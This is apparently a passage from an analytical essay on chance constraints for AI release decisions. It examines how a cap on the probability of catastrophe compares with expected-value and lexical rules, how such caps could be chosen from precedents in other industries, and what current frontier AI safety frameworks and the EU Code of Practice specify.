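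The writer can prevent this by making the individual caps add up to α, because the probability of at least one event is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. But with five caps of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a release with a 3 × 10⁻⁵ risk from cyberattacks and no other risk would fail, even though its total risk is less than a third of α. Individual caps have a practical advantage, since specialists in biology and in computer security can each check their own. With a joint cap, someone must combine the estimates and avoid counting the same catastrophe twice, as might happen if a thief used a stolen model to make a weapon. A joint cap is still better for the final decision, because it limits the total risk, which is what matters to the people at risk.

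Finally, there may be no option that meets the cap. Charnes and colleagues' general definition begins "Select, if one exists", which leaves open what to do if none does. If the cap were 5 × 10⁻⁷, even withholding the model would break it. Doing nothing amounts to withholding, so the developer would have to choose an option that breaks the cap. It might then argue that, since every option does, it may as well take the most profitable one.

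This could easily happen to a developer that complied at first. Suppose researchers discover a dangerous new use for a model whose weights are already public. The risk rises above the cap, and no available option lowers it enough. A cap on added risk can always be met, because the baseline adds zero by definition, but the danger is the same. A better solution is to state a fallback in advance. The simplest is to take the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and report the breach to whoever oversees the rule.

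### A lexical order that stops at the cap

With that fallback, the cap becomes a complete ranking of the options, and it has the same form as the lists in lexicographic expected utility. Each option gets two entries:

**(min(α − p, 0), B)**

The first entry is the smaller of α − p and zero, so it is zero for every option that meets the cap and negative for every option that exceeds it.

| Option | First entry at α = 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Second entry |
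|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted | 0 | 60 |
| Monitored | 0 | 95 |
| Standard | 0 | 100 |
| Unfiltered | −3 × 10⁻⁴ | 130 |

The cap puts four of the options in a tie on the first entry, which is how benefit comes to matter.

If α is zero, the first entry is −p and the rule is lexical priority. If α is 1, the first entry is always zero and the developer maximizes benefit with no regard for catastrophe. The cap is therefore a compromise between lexical priority and ignoring catastrophe. No value of α produces the expected value rule, because none makes the developer weigh benefit against the probability of catastrophe.

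Shakerinava and colleagues show the difference with an agent looking for a short route to a target past an unsafe area. Under lexical priority, or with a cap of zero, the agent goes all the way around the area. If the cap is above zero, or if danger carries a finite penalty, the agent may cut through part of the area to save distance.

Economists have used similar rules to describe how people at risk of disaster make decisions. In *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, Roumasset (2023) proposes one such rule, lexicographic safety first, as a substitute for expected utility theory.

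In *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, Arzac (1974) breaks the investor's ties in expected wealth by choosing the lower probability of ruin. Adding −p as a third entry in the list does the same for the AI developer. This is a harmless improvement, but it would not change the choice between standard and monitored release, because their benefits differ by 5 units.

### The loss figure behind a cap

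Anyone who reviews a cap will want to know how bad it assumes a catastrophe to be. One way to find out is to compare the choices made under it with those of the expected value rule. Suppose the developer rejects an option y in favour of a safer and less beneficial option x. The expected value rule agrees only if:

**L > (B(y) − B(x)) / (p(y) − p(x))**

The range for standard release runs from 30 / (3.01 × 10⁻⁴), or about 99,700, to 5 / (3.9 × 10⁻⁵), or about 128,200. The lower end comes from rejecting unfiltered release, and the upper end from accepting the extra risk of standard release over monitored release. The same calculation for every option gives the following ranges:

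| Option chosen | Caps that lead to it | Loss figures that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to just under 2 × 10⁻⁵ | above 3.16 million |
| Restricted | 2 × 10⁻⁵ to just under 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 875,000 to 3.16 million |
| Monitored | 6 × 10⁻⁵ to just under 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 128,200 to 875,000 |
| Standard | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ to just under 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 99,700 to 128,200 |
| Unfiltered | 4 × 10⁻⁴ or more | below 99,700 |

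The two rules agree on the options in the table but diverge when the options change, most sharply when one of them is just above the cap. Suppose better filters of some other kind lowered the probability for unfiltered release to 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ and left its benefit at 130. The cap would still forbid it, and the developer would give up 30 units of benefit to avoid only 2 × 10⁻⁶ of extra probability. The expected value rule would agree only if L were above 15 million, but choosing standard over monitored release still requires an L below 128,200. At $10 million per unit, the developer would be treating the same catastrophe as worse than a $150 trillion loss in one comparison and less bad than a $1.3 trillion loss in the other.

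*Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) shows that under expected utility theory, the share of utility that a decision-maker can give up to prevent a catastrophe has a maximum, which falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. At an L of 200,000, for example, reducing that probability by 2 × 10⁻⁶ is worth at most 0.4 units. The cap does not always justify larger sacrifices, though it may appeal to someone who finds this limit too low. If both options' probabilities of catastrophe are below α, the cap assigns no value to avoiding a risk twenty times as large.

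Arzac explains why no choice of L can repair the mismatch, using a result by Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. If investors care only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and accept the axioms of expected utility, they must follow the expected value rule. That is, they must maximize expected wealth plus a negative constant c times the probability of ruin, where the size of c is the loss figure L. A fixed cap breaks the axioms because no gain in wealth, however large, can compensate for even a small increase in the probability of ruin above α.

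Arzac notes that supporters of chance constraints admit that the final choice of α may depend on what the investor gains by raising it. He suggests finding the best portfolio for every possible cap and choosing among the results. Even this can produce choices that no loss figure supports. In his example, there are three candidate portfolios:

| Caps that lead to it | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
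|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to just under 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 0.55 to just under 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.75 | 1.12 |

A coin toss between the safest and the riskiest portfolio has the same probability of ruin as the middle one, 0.55, but a higher expected wealth, 1.005. At least one of the outer portfolios is therefore better than the middle one, whatever the loss figure. The same would happen in the release example if monitored release were worth only 70 units. A cap of 7 × 10⁻⁵ would select monitored release, but the expected value rule would rank restricted release above it at any L above 250,000 and standard release above it at any L below about 769,000. These ranges cover every L, so the expected value rule would never select monitored release.

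This objection is serious if the cap is meant to express the developer's values. It is weaker if a regulator imposes the cap, since the regulator may want a limit that holds even when the two disagree about L. But the regulator should then expect the cap to produce some decisions that neither side would have made by weighing benefits and drawbacks.

### Gambling on a forbidden release

The cap also leads to a strange result when the developer can choose at random. Suppose the developer draws a number that gives unfiltered release a 0.33% chance and standard release the remaining 99.67%. The probability of catastrophe is then:

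**0.9967 × 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.0033 × 4 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 9.999 × 10⁻⁵**

This is just within the cap, and the expected benefit rises from 100 to 100.1. The developer should therefore prefer the lottery to standard release, even though one of its two outcomes is a release the cap forbids. Standard release is 1 × 10⁻⁶ below the cap, and the gain comes from using up that margin.

This violates independence. The developer prefers standard release to unfiltered release. Mixing each with a 99.67% chance of standard release gives standard release in the first case and the lottery in the second. Independence therefore requires the developer to prefer standard release to the lottery, but the developer prefers the lottery.

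By Hausner's theorem, lexical rankings satisfy independence when every entry in the list is an expected value, but the first entry here is not one. Unfiltered release has a first entry of −3 × 10⁻⁴ and standard release has zero, so if the first entry were an expected value, the lottery's would be about −1 × 10⁻⁶. It is actually zero, because the lottery's total risk stays within the cap.

The cap also violates continuity. Standard release ranks above monitored release, which ranks above unfiltered release. Continuity requires some mixture of standard and unfiltered release to be exactly as good as monitored release. But any mixture that meets the cap has at least 100 units of benefit and ranks above monitored release, and any mixture that exceeds the cap ranks below it, so no mixture is exactly as good.

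*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines the claim that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward, and finds the same two failures. In its example, an agent chooses left or right twice and must maximize one reward while keeping the expected value of another at zero or above. The agent prefers one lottery to a second because only the first satisfies the constraint. When each is mixed equally with the same third outcome, both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the agent prefers the one containing the second lottery because its main reward is higher.

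Few boards would approve an AI release by lottery. It would also be odd to tell the public, after an unlucky draw, that a release at four times the cap was permissible because that draw had been unlikely. Applying the cap to each release the developer might make, instead of to the lottery as a whole, would exclude such schemes.

Banning deliberate randomization would not be enough, because an ordinary plan can contain a lottery. If a rival has a 0.33% chance of releasing unfiltered first, then "release unfiltered if a rival does so first" is such a plan. Charnes and colleagues distinguish constraints on the overall probability, averaged over what the decision-maker might learn before acting, from constraints on the probability conditional on what they have learned. A conditional constraint would rule out the plan, because the developer would have to meet the cap after seeing what the rival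 had done.

### Caps on a series of decisions

Engineers face the same problem when they design controllers that act many times. They often use a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward and determines the probability of each possible next state. In a constrained version, the controller maximizes the expected total of one reward while keeping other totals within limits. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gives a unified treatment of these problems, with examples such as maximizing throughput while limiting delays. To cap the probability of catastrophe, let a second reward be −1 for a catastrophe and zero for everything else. Its expected total is then −p, and the constraint is that this total must be at least −α.

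The best policy under such a constraint may have to randomize, and it may depend on where the process starts. Szepesvári (2020) shows both with a two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. In the left state, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn a main reward of 1 and a second reward of −1. In the right state, it can only stay, earning 1 of each reward. Only the first step counts, and the expected second reward must not be negative.

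If the agent always starts on the left, it must stay there, because moving would break the constraint. If it has a 75% chance of starting on the left, its best policy there is to stay with probability 2/3 and move with probability 1/3. This gives an expected main reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 if it always stays. If the chance of starting on the left is 50% or less, the agent can always move.

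How the agent should act on the left therefore depends on how likely it was to start on the right, even though it can see that it didn't. It can take more risk now because it might have had a safe start. For an AI developer, this would mean releasing a dangerous model because the model could have turned out to be safe, which is hard to justify to anyone the model harms. It also gives the developer a reason to change its plan once it learns which case it is in.

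Lexical priority and the expected value rule avoid both problems, because they keep independence.

One might try to avoid randomizing by replacing the constraint with a penalty on the probability of catastrophe, set at the constraint's shadow price. The shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit loosens. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (Asch, Garénaux Gruau and Bodin, 2026) uses shadow prices to calculate what extra capacity at a computing centre would save. In the release example, if lotteries are available, raising the cap by 1 × 10⁻⁶ allows another 0.33% chance of unfiltered release, worth about 0.1 units. The shadow price is therefore about 99,700 units per unit of probability, which is the lower end of the range of loss figures for standard release.

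But Szepesvári shows that using this price as a penalty does not recover the constrained solution. At a loss figure of exactly 30 / (3.01 × 10⁻⁴), standard release, unfiltered release and every lottery between them have the same expected value, about 90.1. The expected value rule therefore does not exclude the lotteries that break the cap, and the developer would still need the constraint to pick out the right one.

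The randomizing required is at least limited. *Optimal policies for constrained average‐cost Markov decision processes* (2011) shows that, under mild conditions, a problem with m constraints has a best policy that mixes at most m + 1 deterministic ones. A single cap therefore needs at most two, as in the lottery between standard and unfiltered release. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, in problems with finitely many states, the controller never has to randomize in more states than there are constraints.

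Szepesvári also considers banning randomization, since people find it hard to hold anyone accountable for a decision made at random. But checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The best deterministic policy can also be far worse than the best randomized one, in the extreme case by the whole difference between the best and worst policies available. Neither problem is a good reason for a developer with five options to allow lotteries, because checking five probabilities is quick and the ban loses only 0.1 units of benefit.

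## Choosing the number

To use a chance constraint, someone must choose α. In the release example, a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ permits standard release, while a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁵ permits only withholding. The expected value rule similarly requires someone to choose the loss figure L, while lexical priority requires neither number.

Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on setting such limits, so they looked at what regulators in other industries had done. Most had apparently copied a figure from another industry or country. Some had looked at everyday risks that people already accept, such as driving, and a few had weighed costs against benefits.

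### Precedents from other hazards

Copying a limit from another industry is quick, and it treats similar risks alike. If the public accepts a level of risk from nuclear plants, it has some reason to accept the same level from an AI system with comparable benefits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 × 10⁻⁴ per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 × 10⁻⁶. Many regulators limit the risk to any one person to 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year, possibly because they copied each other.

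However, this limit would allow a catastrophe that was certain to happen if it killed 5,000 of the world's 8 billion people, because the average person's risk would be only about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The limit is equivalent to a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁶ on the probability of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe kills everyone.

Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and these limits vary widely. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable probabilities from 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year for transporting dangerous substances in the UK down to 1 × 10⁻¹¹ for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, a limit 100,000 times stricter.

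Some limits also tighten faster than the death toll grows. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit on the probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths is 1 × 10⁻⁵ / N² a year. That is 1 × 10⁻⁵ for ten deaths and 1 × 10⁻⁹ for 1,000. Under the expected value rule with a loss proportional to deaths, a hundredfold increase in deaths would justify a limit a hundred times lower. The Dutch limit is 10,000 times lower, which implies that one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths.

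The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists many more figures. It puts the limit on the annual probability of a large release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant at about 1 × 10⁻⁵ in the United States and 1 × 10⁻⁷ in France. Its author compiled the figures with help from a language model, so anyone writing a rule should check them against the original standards.

Applied to the AI release as annual caps, these precedents lead to very different decisions:

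| Precedent | Annual figure | Option the cap would select |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, unacceptable above | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Standard |
| US nuclear, large release | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Withhold |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable below | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Withhold |
| French nuclear, large release | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | None meets the cap |
| Dutch nuclear formula at 5,000 deaths | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | None meets the cap |

The figures concern different events, from the death of one person to the deaths of thousands, and a developer free to choose among them could justify almost any cap above 1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A precedent is useful only if the event, the period and the benefits are comparable. The set of accidents covered matters too. US space regulators used to apply a limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ to each of three launch hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced them with a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for all three combined. The total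 hardly changed, but a developer who used the older figure as a cap on total risk would have set a limit about three times stricter than the regulators' own.

### Comparison with background risk

Another approach is to allow a new activity to add only a small fraction to the risks people already face. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* describes a US goal of this kind for nuclear plants, that a plant should add less than 0.1% to the background risk of dying from cancer or in an accident. Such a limit is easy to explain to the public and shows that the new risk is small compared with existing ones.

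For AI catastrophes, the resulting cap depends heavily on the severity line. Wars, epidemics and earthquakes kill thousands of people in most years. If the background rate of events past OpenAI's line is about one a year, 0.1% of it is 1 × 10⁻³, a cap loose enough to permit unfiltered release. If the line is instead close to human extinction and the background probability is 1 in 10,000 a year, the same 0.1% gives a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁷, which even withholding the model would exceed.

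A percentage also allows more added harm where the existing harm is greater. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would do much more harm than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. They recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms.

The background risk can also change. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns of "risk creep" when developers compare each model with what is already available. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, it ends up about 2.6 times as high, though each increase looked modest. At the time of the report, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model. A fixed baseline prevents this creep, but the Forum worries that it could put careful developers at a disadvantage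 if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

### Working back from a loss figure

A regulator can also derive a cap from the expected value rule. Suppose it counts only deaths and values each at $10 million, or one unit of benefit. It expects 99% of catastrophes past the severity line to kill 10,000 people and 1% to kill 100 million. The average catastrophe then kills 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 100,000,000 people, so L is about 1.01 million. The 1% of catastrophes that kill 100 million people account for nearly all of L.

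The regulator can now go through the release table one step at a time, comparing the benefit of each step with the loss it adds:

| Step | Added benefit | Added probability | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold to restricted | 60 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 19.2 |
| Restricted to monitored | 35 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 40.4 |
| Monitored to standard | 5 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 39.4 |
| Standard to unfiltered | 30 | 3.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 304 |

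Only the step to restricted release is worth taking. The cap should therefore be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, so that restricted release passes, and below 6 × 10⁻⁵, so that monitored release fails. The regulator might choose 4 × 10⁻⁵.

If the cap is set at the probability of catastrophe where a typical release breaks even, a developer can take risks that cancel almost the entire benefit. This probability is the release's benefit divided by L. For standard release, it is 100 / 1.01 million, or about 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. Standard release would just pass this cap, with an expected value of about 0.02, while restricted release has an expected value of 39.8.

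The result depends heavily on the regulator's guess about what share of catastrophes would kill 100 million people. If the share were 0.1%, L would be about 110,000, standard release would be best, and the cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ would be about right. If it were 5%, L would be about 5 million, and the cap should permit only withholding.

The advantage of this method is that critics can dispute each assumption separately. For example, they could replace the value placed on a death with their own and recalculate the cap.

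A derived cap also goes out of date when the benefits change. If every option in the table became twice as beneficial, the step to monitored release would be worth taking, and the cap should rise to at least 6 × 10⁻⁵. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators often say benefits should not excuse a risk above the limit. They interpret this as a rule for applying the limit, and argue that benefits should always count when setting it. A regulator could therefore review the cap every year or two. Recalculating it for each release would turn it back into the expected value rule.

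Shipping regulators similarly worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because it may leave out benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

### Who should decide

These methods all involve value judgments, such as how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when a mistake is irreversible. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally make these judgments, because the public bears much of the harm and companies have weaker incentives to protect it. It also helps to set the cap before estimating the risk, because a company that already has an estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ can easily persuade itself that a cap of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ is acceptable.

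For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in 2024 about 98 statements and scored their answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average score, −1.43. Participants also tended to disagree that governments alone should set them (−0.42). Most wanted several groups to be involved.

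Almost a third of the experts neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical values or ranges, the highest neutral share for any statement. The experts tended to reject a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67), which is the simplest form of cap. No survey question directly addressed whether thresholds are a good idea, and the wording may have suggested that they are.

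Surveys like this can show who the public or experts would trust to choose a cap. Getting a number from them would require questions about specific probabilities and benefits, and people may find it hard to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. A deliberative panel with time to work through examples like the release table might do better. A regulator could use the panel's answers to choose the value of a death or the margin for error, then derive the cap from those.

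### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs more safeguards. One example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen. Koessler and colleagues distinguish these from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. A cap on the probability of catastrophe is a risk threshold.

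Some laws also use compute thresholds, which depend on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Computation is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher guide to the harm the model might cause. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need a closer look.

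They recommend using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. Suppose a biological attack is the only catastrophe to fear from a model, and the cap is 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Experts estimate that a dangerous group tries to use the model once every five years, and that one attempt in ten gets past the filters. This gives 0.02 assisted attempts a year, so the model meets the cap if no more than 0.5% of them succeed. The developer would set the capability threshold at the level of help that would raise the success rate to 0.5%. If better filters let through only one attempt in a hundred, the threshold could rise to the level that would give a 5% success rate.

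The threshold appeals to developers mainly because, once it is in place, staff can test what the model can do without estimating the probability of catastrophe each time. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that aviation regulators can set probabilities because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers lack such data, may face new kinds of failure, and struggle to model how people will use their systems.

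But a capability threshold that isn't based on a risk threshold might correspond to any level of risk. A developer could set a biology threshold that implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe and a cyber threshold that implies a 1 in 1,000 chance, without noticing the difference. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and gave less thought to how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict, since the harm might be unlikely if attackers lack access to the model or society has good defences.

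In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (0.70 on average), while those in the private sector were roughly neutral (−0.08).

### What AI rules and frameworks specify

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, so they could keep the promise without choosing a probability.

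According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' frameworks typically had two stages in mid-2025. A model first reached a capability threshold, and the developer then decided whether its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. A cap would fit naturally into the second stage, but the frameworks stated the standard in words rather than as a probability. OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk", and Amazon asked whether they "appropriately mitigate the risks".

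In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, and none provided for estimating probabilities. OpenAI has since replaced the version they reviewed. In late 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommended stating a maximum risk for each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

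Anthropic has also reorganized its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect in July has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports. Risk reports would be a natural place to compare an estimated probability with a cap.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to a chance constraint. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign up must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and may proceed with a model only if they determine its risks are acceptable. They must include a safety margin in case their assessments are wrong or their safeguards fail.

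However, the Code lets each company set its own limit. Companies must define tiers of risk by what models can do, and may add estimates of risk. They can express probabilities in words, such as "unlikely". A company can therefore follow these measures without stating a numerical cap, although it must justify its criteria and explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable.

### Should developers publish a number?

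Collman and colleagues, writing for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series but not on behalf of the whole institute, think the missing numbers hide unreasonable confidence. A framework that lists known dangers and guards against each one rests on the implicit assumption that all other dangers are unlikely enough to ignore. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its 2025 commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk may not be small, so Anthropic could justify the omission by showing that the risk was below some percentage, but not by pointing to its own uncertainty.

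They expect critics to attack any number a company publishes, and consider this a benefit, because critics cannot correct an estimate that stays hidden. They also point to NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop. They think companies have a reason to avoid making honest estimates for AI, because those estimates would be unacceptably high.

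The Frontier Model Forum had made the opposing case before the essay appeared. It argued that reliable estimates are not yet available, so decisions based on them could be worse than decisions based on capability tests, and that published numbers might look more precise than they are. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit rewards companies for producing low estimates. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* favors far more caution about AI, but it also opposes rules that would invite "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

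Part of this disagreement comes from treating the cap and the estimate as one number. The cap is the highest acceptable risk, and a company can choose it without estimating the risk of any particular model. Poor estimates are a good reason to leave a margin below the cap, or to use it alongside capability tests, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, but a weak reason to keep the cap secret or not have one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that organizations normally set criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they analyse the risks.

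Advocates of risk thresholds for AI often leave the number blank. Koessler and colleagues illustrate the idea with a rule that the likelihood of criminals causing "X amount of economic damage" must not rise by more than "Y percentage points". Collman and colleagues refer to a risk "below X%", and the EU Code's example of a numerical estimate is "X-Y%". Koessler and colleagues do mention a figure of 0.01% for biological weapons, but only as an illustration.

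*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* goes a little further, arguing that tolerance for AI risk should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper. It gives no figure for AI, but its figures for US buildings suggest a rough upper limit. For homes, businesses and most other structures, the target annual probability of the most serious type of failure is about 7 × 10⁻⁷. A cap at that level would rule out all five release options, including withholding, so the developer would have to improve its security to comply.

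## Is any sharp threshold arbitrary?

A critic can ask why a regulator chose a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ rather than 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and none of the methods for choosing the number is precise enough to justify the difference. Two other objections to thresholds are less familiar but more serious. Under a cap, a negligible change in probability can reverse the decision, however much benefit is at stake. The decision can also depend on how somebody divides the risk into acts, outcomes or periods.

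### Why here, and why so abruptly?

Moral philosophers have raised the same complaints about rules that forbid an act once the probability of wrongdoing passes a threshold. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, imagines someone who has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. A threshold rule might permit going to the game if the probability of having promised is 0.27, but strictly prohibit it at 0.28. Tarsney asks why the verdict should change so suddenly, why it should change at that point, and how anyone could locate that point.

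In the release example, any cap from 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ to just under 4 × 10⁻⁴ leads to standard release, so the developer makes the same choice under a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ as under one of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Small differences in the cap matter only when an option's probability of catastrophe is close to the cap.

The abruptness of the cap is harder to dismiss. The expected value rule also switches between options, but it does so where they are equally good, so a developer who ends up slightly on the wrong side loses almost nothing. At an L of 120,000, for example, it switches from standard to monitored release when the probability of catastrophe from standard release passes about 1.02 × 10⁻⁴. When that probability passes the cap, however, the developer must give up standard release and loses the whole difference in benefit, which is 5 units in the table and would be 5,000 if standard release were worth 5,095.

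The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of continuity for permissions, under which an option that is wrong to choose should still be wrong after a very slight change in the probabilities. A sharp cap violates this condition. Suppose standard release has a probability of catastrophe of exactly 1 × 10⁻⁴, which just meets the cap. Choosing monitored release is then wrong, because standard release is allowed and has more benefit. If the probability for standard release rises by one in a trillion, monitored release becomes required.

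### Splitting the risk

Suppose a developer reviews its release every Monday and applies the cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ to the coming week. Unfiltered release has a catastrophe probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ over the year, or about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ a week if the risk is spread evenly. It passes every review, so the developer runs it all year even though its annual risk is four times the annual cap. Even a release with an annual probability of 0.5% would pass.

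Dividing the cap by 52 as well gives a weekly limit of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, but a release can meet the annual cap and still break this limit. Suppose standard release is most dangerous at the start, when attackers first probe it, so that the probability is 1 × 10⁻⁵ in the first week and about 1.75 × 10⁻⁶ in each of the others. The total for the year is still 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the annual cap, but the first week's probability is about five times the weekly limit.

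Acts can be split too. Huemer considers the view that creating a great work of art matters more than any amount of poverty relief, if the chance of success exceeds some threshold. A donor has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. If the donor makes one gift to both, the combined chance is above the threshold and art comes first, but if the donor makes two separate gifts, each falls short and the money should go to the poor. An AI company could similarly describe a chatbot and a coding tool as one release or two. Counting everything the company does as a single act would remove that choice for one company, but it wouldn't solve the problem for several companies that have to share a cap.

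Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, gives a case much like Smith's poisonous pills. Two military commanders want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.004 probability of going astray, and each commander may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003. If the first missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If the second does, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians inside and the other with 101. The first commander faces one bad outcome with a probability of 0.004 and may not fire. The second faces two bad outcomes with a probability of 0.002 each, ignores both and fires, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

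One might lower the threshold whenever there are more outcomes to consider. Barrington replies with a third commander, whose missile has a risk of malfunction just under 0.003, which is small enough to ignore, so he is permitted to fire. Suppose he will also win one of a large number of different prizes if the test goes well. Each successful outcome is then so improbable that he would have to ignore it too, unless the threshold is lowered. But lowering it also makes him consider the malfunction, so he may no longer be permitted to fire, even though the only change was the offer of a prize.

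A cap on the total probability of catastrophe avoids both cases, because it treats all the ways of killing civilians as one event. Barrington recommends the same change, judging an act by the probability that it violates a duty instead of the probability of each situation in which it would. Splitting one act into several, or one period into shorter ones, can still bring each part under the cap.

### Differences below the line

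Barrington's next objection applies to caps as well. A clinician may ignore any risk below 1 in 500,000 of killing a patient. An ordinary dose of vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Mixing in a certain chemical turns the dose pink and raises the chance to 1 in a million. Since she ignores both risks, she has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose, although the pink one is a hundred times deadlier and no better in any other way.

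A threshold of 1 in 50 million, between the two risks, gives the right answer until a new vaccine arrives with a risk of 1 in a billion. The new vaccine ranks best only if the threshold is below 1 in 100 million. But then the ordinary dose ranks level with the pink one and below giving no vaccine, so adding a third vaccine has changed the ranking of the first two.

Under a cap, the clinician could break the tie by choosing the less risky dose, but any small advantage of the pink dose would outweigh its extra danger. If the colour made doses slightly easier to count, she would have to choose the pink dose.

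Barrington's own rule, filtered maximization, deals with this by combining a threshold with expected value. The decision-maker first discards every act whose expected violation of duty, which depends on both probability and severity, is too large. They then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value, still counting a possible violation as a loss. If the developer uses the cap as the filter and then applies an L of 200,000, it discards unfiltered release and chooses monitored release, which scores 83 against 80.2 for standard release.

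This is a clear improvement on a plain cap, but the ranking still jumps at the threshold. Barrington thinks the rule satisfies the continuity axiom, but the release table appears to be a counterexample. Monitored release ranks above restricted release, which ranks above unfiltered release, so continuity requires some lottery between monitored and unfiltered release to be exactly as good as restricted release. No lottery is, because any that passes the filter scores at least 79, compared with 56 for restricted release, and any that fails the filter ranks below restricted release.

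### In defence of a fixed number

A defender of the cap can admit that nothing singles out 1 × 10⁻⁴ but argue that this doesn't matter. Nobody can explain why a speed limit should be 30 miles an hour instead of 31, but in most towns 5 would be too low and 100 too high, and drivers need some number. Any number in the vague region between clearly too low and clearly too high is reasonable.

This is a good answer if the vague region is narrow, but for AI it is very wide. Precedents from other industries run from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to below 1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and caps between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁴ can select any of the five release options. A regulator therefore needs an argument for choosing 1 × 10⁻⁴ over 1 × 10⁻⁵, even if it doesn't need one for choosing 1 × 10⁻⁴ over 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

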